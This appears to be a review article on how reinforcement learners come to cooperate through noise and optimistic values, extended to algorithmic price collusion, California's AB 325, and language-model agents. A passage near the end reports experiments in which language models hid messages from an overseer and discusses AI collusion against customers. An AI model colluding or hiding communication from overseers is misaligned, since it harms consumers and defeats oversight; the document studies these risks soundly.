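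With exploration, the theorem is somewhat weaker. If α and ε are small enough, the players reach either Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. (Bertrand and colleagues use ε for the full probability of taking the lower-valued action, which is ε/2 here. The values below are converted.)

Bertrand and colleagues tested the theorem in a mild version of the game, equivalent to T = 1.125 and S = −0.125, with δ = 0.6. For each combination of α and ε, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds, starting from optimistic values. Cooperation was likely when both α and ε were small, and no run cooperated at ε = 0.4. They attribute this failure to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift no longer being stable there. That does not seem right, because Geng and colleagues' condition for Q-learning requires only that δ exceed about 0.38. Too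 much exploration may instead have kept the learners from reaching the strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn similarly found little cooperation at ε = 0.3, although the strategy was stable.

Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network, first against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against itself while exploration declined. It moved from All-Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift after about 6,000 iterations. A random opponent often cooperates, so training against one teaches the network to defect and gives it high estimates of future reward. The result is interesting because updating a network for one state usually changes its estimates for others, so untested values do not stay fixed as they do in a table.

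At δ = 0.99, the theorem requires a starting value between about 50 and 100 for cooperating after mutual cooperation, and between 0 and 50 for cooperating after mutual defection. Without the range of Barfuss and Meylahn's starting values, we cannot tell how many of their runs met these conditions, or how much of their 2023 result optimism could explain.

Barfuss and Meylahn's agents also had separate tables. Players who share a table make the same move unless they explore, so without exploration neither cooperates alone. With separate tables, one agent may become willing to cooperate before the other. It then earns S and lowers its estimate. Bertrand and colleagues say that self-play is crucial to their proofs and that separate learners would require analyzing how often the process visits each strategy in the long run. They cite Barfuss and Meylahn's online simulation as evidence that separate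 learners still cooperate most of the time while switching between strategies. Optimistic starting values can explain why learners first reach cooperation, but continued switching requires some source of noise.

### When noise favours cooperation

Geng and colleagues provide the best theoretical support for the noise explanation. For a given state and action, the random part of one update has a standard deviation of roughly

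α √(V / (Kp))

where p is the share of rounds in which the agent takes that action in that state, and V is the variance of the evidence from one such round. As in Galla's earlier work, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Barfuss and Meylahn then calculate how often this noise moves learners between cooperation and defection in a one-shot Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or either can defect and catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets the least, so each does best by matching the other's choice. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore stable. The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, where 1 > T > 0 > S.

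For rare exploration and batches large enough to include many exploratory moves, the rates of switching depend on K as follows:

cooperation to defection: exp[ −K(1 − T)² / (αT²) ]

defection to cooperation: exp[ −KS² / (α(1 − S)²) ]

Geng and colleagues simulated a game with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 2 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Rescaled, these give T = 1/3 and S = −1/3, so the exponents are −4K/α for leaving cooperation and −K/(16α) for leaving defection. At α = 0.1, adding ten rounds to the batch multiplies the typical wait to leave defection by about 500 and the wait to leave cooperation by e⁴⁰⁰. The simulated learners started in defection and quickly came to cooperate when batches were small, but remained stuck in defection when batches were large.

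The asymmetry comes from the payoffs of exploratory moves. A defecting agent that tries cooperation gets 0 or 4, depending on its partner, so a few lucky tries can easily hide a true disadvantage of only 1. A cooperating agent that tries defection gets 2 or 1, so its estimate varies much less, and it would have to overlook a disadvantage of 2.

Geng and colleagues conclude that noise favours cooperation when cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Here cooperation earns an average of 2 against such a partner, and defection earns 1.5. Their formulas also imply that learners can leave defection more readily than they leave cooperation even when defection is risk-dominant, as it is with T = 0.5 and S = −0.8.

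Applying this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma requires simplifying assumptions. If agents could choose only between All-Defect and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift for the whole game, they would be playing a Stag Hunt. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates every other round against All-Defect, so the average payoffs are T/2 for the defector and S/2 for its partner. In the T = 1.5 game these are 0.75 and −0.1, which makes Win-Stay, Lose-Shift risk-dominant, as it is in the T = 1.25 game. But real learners change their move in one state at a time and pass through other strategies on the way. The calculation also assumes self-play.

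The Stag Hunt formula also gives the wrong numbers for the repeated game. With K = 4096 and α = 0.3, its exponent for leaving defection would be about −850, so no simulation would ever show agents leaving. All-Defect agents can leave sooner in the repeated game because some of their experiences are extremely rare. For cooperating after mutual cooperation, Kp is only about 0.5, far too small for the formula to apply. The values most exposed to sampling error also often receive no update, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

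This may also explain why batch size had no consistent effect in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations. At ε = 0.1, an All-Defect agent tries this move about 0.1 times per batch when the batch size K is 1,000, and about 1.3 times when K is 10,000. When a batch contains a single lucky round, that round shifts the estimate by the same amount whatever the batch size. Larger batches contain such rounds more often, but there are fewer batches, so the number of escapes per round changes little.

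Geng and colleagues simulated the repeated game but did not calculate its switching rates. They used the T = 1.25 game with K = 64, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.999, and every learner initially preferred defection in all four states. Over 100 runs, learners moved from All-Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. However, the exploration rate began at 1 and fell to 0.01. Against a partner that moves at random, constant defection earns 0.625 per round, far more than two defectors earn once exploration is rare. Early learning can therefore give agents optimistic values like those Bertrand and colleagues rely on, so the simulation does not separate the effect of noise from that of optimism.

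A cleaner test would start two separate learners in All-Defect with accurate values, keep ε fixed and leave the values of untried actions unchanged. These learners would not begin with overly optimistic values, and skipping updates would only preserve estimates that were already correct. If they still moved to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and mostly stayed there, sampling error would be the cause.

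## What the result means for AI agents in use

Learning that produces cooperation only after a million rounds is useless to someone who needs it within a thousand. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore advise designers of cooperative algorithms, and regulators of colluding ones, to ask how long agents take to learn cooperation as well as whether they learn it. They add that a learner for practical use must find reasonable strategies against a large class of the algorithms already in use, as well as succeed against a copy of itself.

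For designers of batch learners, they give three criteria for choosing δ, ε, α and K once the situation has fixed T and S:

1. The cooperative pair of strategies is stable and has a relatively large basin of attraction.
2. Its advantage in stability over the other pairs is as large as possible.
3. Learning reaches it as quickly as possible.

These criteria can conflict. Rare exploration enlarges the basin of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but if it is very rare, learning slows. The second criterion is also hard to apply without simulations, because Barfuss and Meylahn have no formula for how well each pair withstands noise.

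The third criterion matters most to anyone who wants to use such agents. If each round is one price change, the approximate learning times in the simulations would mean the following waits.

| Rounds needed | One price an hour | One price a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (batches) | 11 years | 10 weeks |
| 1,000,000 (online) | 114 years | 1.9 years |

A pricing program and its market would rarely stay unchanged for eleven years. They could plausibly stay unchanged for ten weeks, but that figure applies only to batch learners that reprice every minute.

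### What the simulations leave untested

Barfuss and Meylahn studied only pairs of agents. In a larger group, several defectors would have to cooperate in the same round before any of them could learn what follows full cooperation. At ε = 0.1, two defectors do this by accident once in 400 rounds, three once in 8,000, and four once in 160,000. Barfuss and Meylahn leave games with more than two learners, such as harvesting a shared resource, to future work.

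The agents also had only two actions, while a seller can choose among many prices. An agent with fifteen prices and one round of memory has 225 states and 3,375 values to learn, compared with eight values here. Intermediate prices also allow partial cooperation, which isn't possible when the only actions are c and d.

Remembering two rounds instead of one would raise the number of states from 4 to 16 and the number of strategies without randomness from 16 to 65,536. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained learners with this much memory against a range of classic strategies. They used payoffs equivalent to T = 2 and S = −0.5, at which Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cannot be stable, and rewarded the learners for outscoring the opponent as well as for their own payoff. The learners arrived at a different cooperative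 strategy, which usually copies the opponent's last move but forgives a defection in the opening round and cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection.

The new strategy did well in 20-round games against many opponents. Under the rules Su and colleagues describe, however, one accidental defection mid-game would start the same alternating defections as between two Tit-for-Tat players. Their experiment suggests that payoffs, memory and training opponents affect which cooperative strategy learners find, but it does not test the effect of noise in learning.

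Barfuss and Meylahn gave both agents the same α, ε and δ and kept these constant, so their simulations do not show whether a fast learner and a slow one would reach cooperation. Keeping ε constant may matter even more, because designers often reduce exploration over time, and in this game the sampling noise disappears when exploration does. A pair that is still defecting at that point may keep defecting.

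All the agents used ε-greedy choice. Barfuss and Meylahn point out that softmax (Boltzmann) choice differs significantly from it and could give different results. Goll and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed under Boltzmann choice, which is a reason for caution, although their agents had no memory.

Finally, no agent met an unfamiliar or exploiting opponent. Suppose an agent has learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the T = 1.5 game and then meets a new partner that always defects. The agent cooperates every other round and loses an average of 0.1 per round. With batches of 4096 rounds, it would lose roughly 400 before it could change its strategy. It should eventually learn to defect, but the simulations do not show how long this would take.

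### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between two agents can harm others. For example, two sellers cooperate at their customers' expense when both keep their prices high. Defecting would mean undercutting the rival, which customers would prefer. Economists call such cooperation tacit collusion when the sellers reach it without communicating.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude. In the main simulations, two Q-learners sold competing products. Each chose among fifteen prices, remembered both prices from the last round and explored less over time. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, their final profits averaged about 85%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then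 gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial. Random changes in demand lowered the figure to 80% or 70%, depending on how large the changes were.

In one of their robustness checks, the programs started with high values for every price and never explored, and they learned to collude almost perfectly. Demand was fixed, so sampling noise can hardly explain this. The result fits better with the proof by Bertrand and colleagues that optimistic starting values can lead learners to cooperate.

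Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would mean several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. They were still concerned because profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and because firms could train their programs in simulations before using them. To test whether such training transfers, they paired trained programs with new partners and switched off exploration. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, so the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner. The programs then adapted to their new partners in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although their profits ended at a somewhat lower level.

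Meylahn also co-wrote the most detailed criticism of this work, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which argues that the extra profits come too late to matter to the firms. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, profits after about 165 periods have almost no present value, but learning took at least 400,000 periods. During the first 165 periods, the programs set nearly all their prices at random. They still earned more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the available prices were above the competitive price. If the range of prices had been centred on the competitive price, random pricing would have earned over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

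The same argument applies to the 2023 simulations. By den Boer and colleagues' measure, an agent with δ = 0.99 has a horizon of 842 rounds, about a fifth of one 4096-round batch. Discounted to the start of learning, the rewards of cooperation are therefore worth practically nothing to the agents that eventually achieve it. A real firm would usually be far more patient. For example, a firm that changes its prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7% would have δ = 0.9999. But when den Boer and colleagues moved δ towards 1 in a version with two prices, the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria fell to zero. They suggest that the values could not rise far enough before exploration faded.

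If the two prices are the competitive and the monopoly price, the market is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T ≈ 1.27 and S ≈ −0.92. In their two-price simulations, more than half of the runs did not end in collusive strategies. According to their analysis, collusive equilibria exist only once exploration has declined far enough, and learners reach them only if certain chance events then occur within a limited time. This fits Barfuss and Meylahn's view that randomness helps learners reach cooperation, and it suggests why their own learners, which never stopped exploring, reached it more often.

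Another objection is that a competitor could do better with a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, which gradually favours the prices that have earned the most and does not use the rival's last price. At δ = 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. When one switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and the other's fell to 0.26. At δ = 0.95, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference because neither program had time to learn.

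Barfuss and Meylahn also cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on programs that update the values of all prices after each round, including prices they did not charge. These programs learned competitive prices, which supports the idea that leaving some values without updates contributes to cooperation, at least in pricing games.

Den Boer and colleagues set five requirements for a convincing demonstration that algorithms threaten competition:

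- Demand is random.
- The sellers do not know in advance how demand depends on price.
- The gain from collusion is measured by the firms' actual objective.
- The algorithms do not need a synchronized start.
- Each algorithm also performs well against reasonable competitive alternatives.

Barfuss and Meylahn were not trying to meet these requirements, and their simulations meet only the second, in the sense that the agents have to learn the payoffs.

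In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that competition agencies do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that implement a cartel agreement or are programmed to collude. To collude, Q-learners must use the same settings and start at the same moment, which they think suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement. They do not rule out algorithmic collusion, and wrote in their 2022 paper that more sophisticated programs can learn to collude and still respond well to a competitive rival.

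### Evidence from markets and the reach of the law

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. But we cannot tell from the margins alone how the software learned or whether sampling noise played any part.

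California has since changed its antitrust law to address pricing software through Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's letter to fuel companies, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), sets out the main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price.

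As worded, the law does not seem to reach two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices, because each program has only one user and there is no agreement or coercion. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), confirms that the law does not cover a firm's own algorithm if it uses only that firm's data. A program that bases its price on a rival's last price uses competitor data, so this exemption would not protect it, but it would still need a second user to count as a common algorithm.

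A learning program that both sellers licensed from one supplier could meet the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. This arrangement resembles the simulations most closely, because sellers with the same supplier are more likely to have identical learners with identical settings.

The new law makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. According to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, the law prohibits the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the maximum criminal fine for companies has risen from $1 million to $6 million per violation, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater.

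### Agents built on language models

Barfuss and Meylahn's agents keep learning while they interact. An agent built on a language model usually has fixed weights when people use it, so playing a game does not change the model. The agent can still respond to its partner, because the text it receives includes the earlier moves. Its answers may also vary at random, but in the 2023 article's terms this is noise in choices, not an intrinsic fluctuation, because the model makes no updates.

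The mechanism could matter during training, if developers train several models together by reinforcement learning. Each update would then depend on a limited number of interactions, which could give a wrong estimate of the reward for cooperating. However, the 2023 simulations do not show whether such errors would favour cooperation. A language model chooses words from a softmax distribution, and one update can affect many situations at once, as with the neural network that Bertrand and colleagues trained.

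Models with fixed weights may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to sampling noise. Hammond and colleagues discuss a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between agents based on the same model. An agent might cooperate after reasoning that its partner will probably make the same choice.

Hammond and colleagues also report experiments by Motwani and colleagues on secret communication, which could help models collude. One language model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. Without special training for the task, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The experiment did not test cooperation in a repeated dilemma or the effect of sampling noise. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of only a few studies of collusion among language-model agents.

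Barfuss was a major contributor to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Meylahn was not an author. The report treats failure to cooperate and unwanted cooperation as separate dangers. Citing earlier work by Barfuss, it suggests that developers could encourage cooperation by making agents give more weight to future rewards.

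Barfuss and Meylahn both helped write a research agenda, *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025). It describes the randomness of learning as "highly beneficial" for cooperation, but lists the role of intrinsic noise among the open questions. It mentions language models as a way to study how people and machines interact, but does not claim that noise leads language-model agents to cooperate.

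The agenda also gives an example of why learning time matters. Two agents share an environment that is more likely to collapse if they defect. In two runs that started almost identically, learning appeared to settle after about 180 steps and then hardly changed for more than 200 steps. After that, one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection. A test stopped at step 300 would not have shown the difference.

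In the same example, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning. The agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83, but when the discount factor fell again, they continued to cooperate until it reached about 0.7. If pricing algorithms behaved similarly, a regulator who restored the conditions that existed before collusion began might not end it. These calculations use exact averages, so they don't show whether sampling noise would end collusion sooner.
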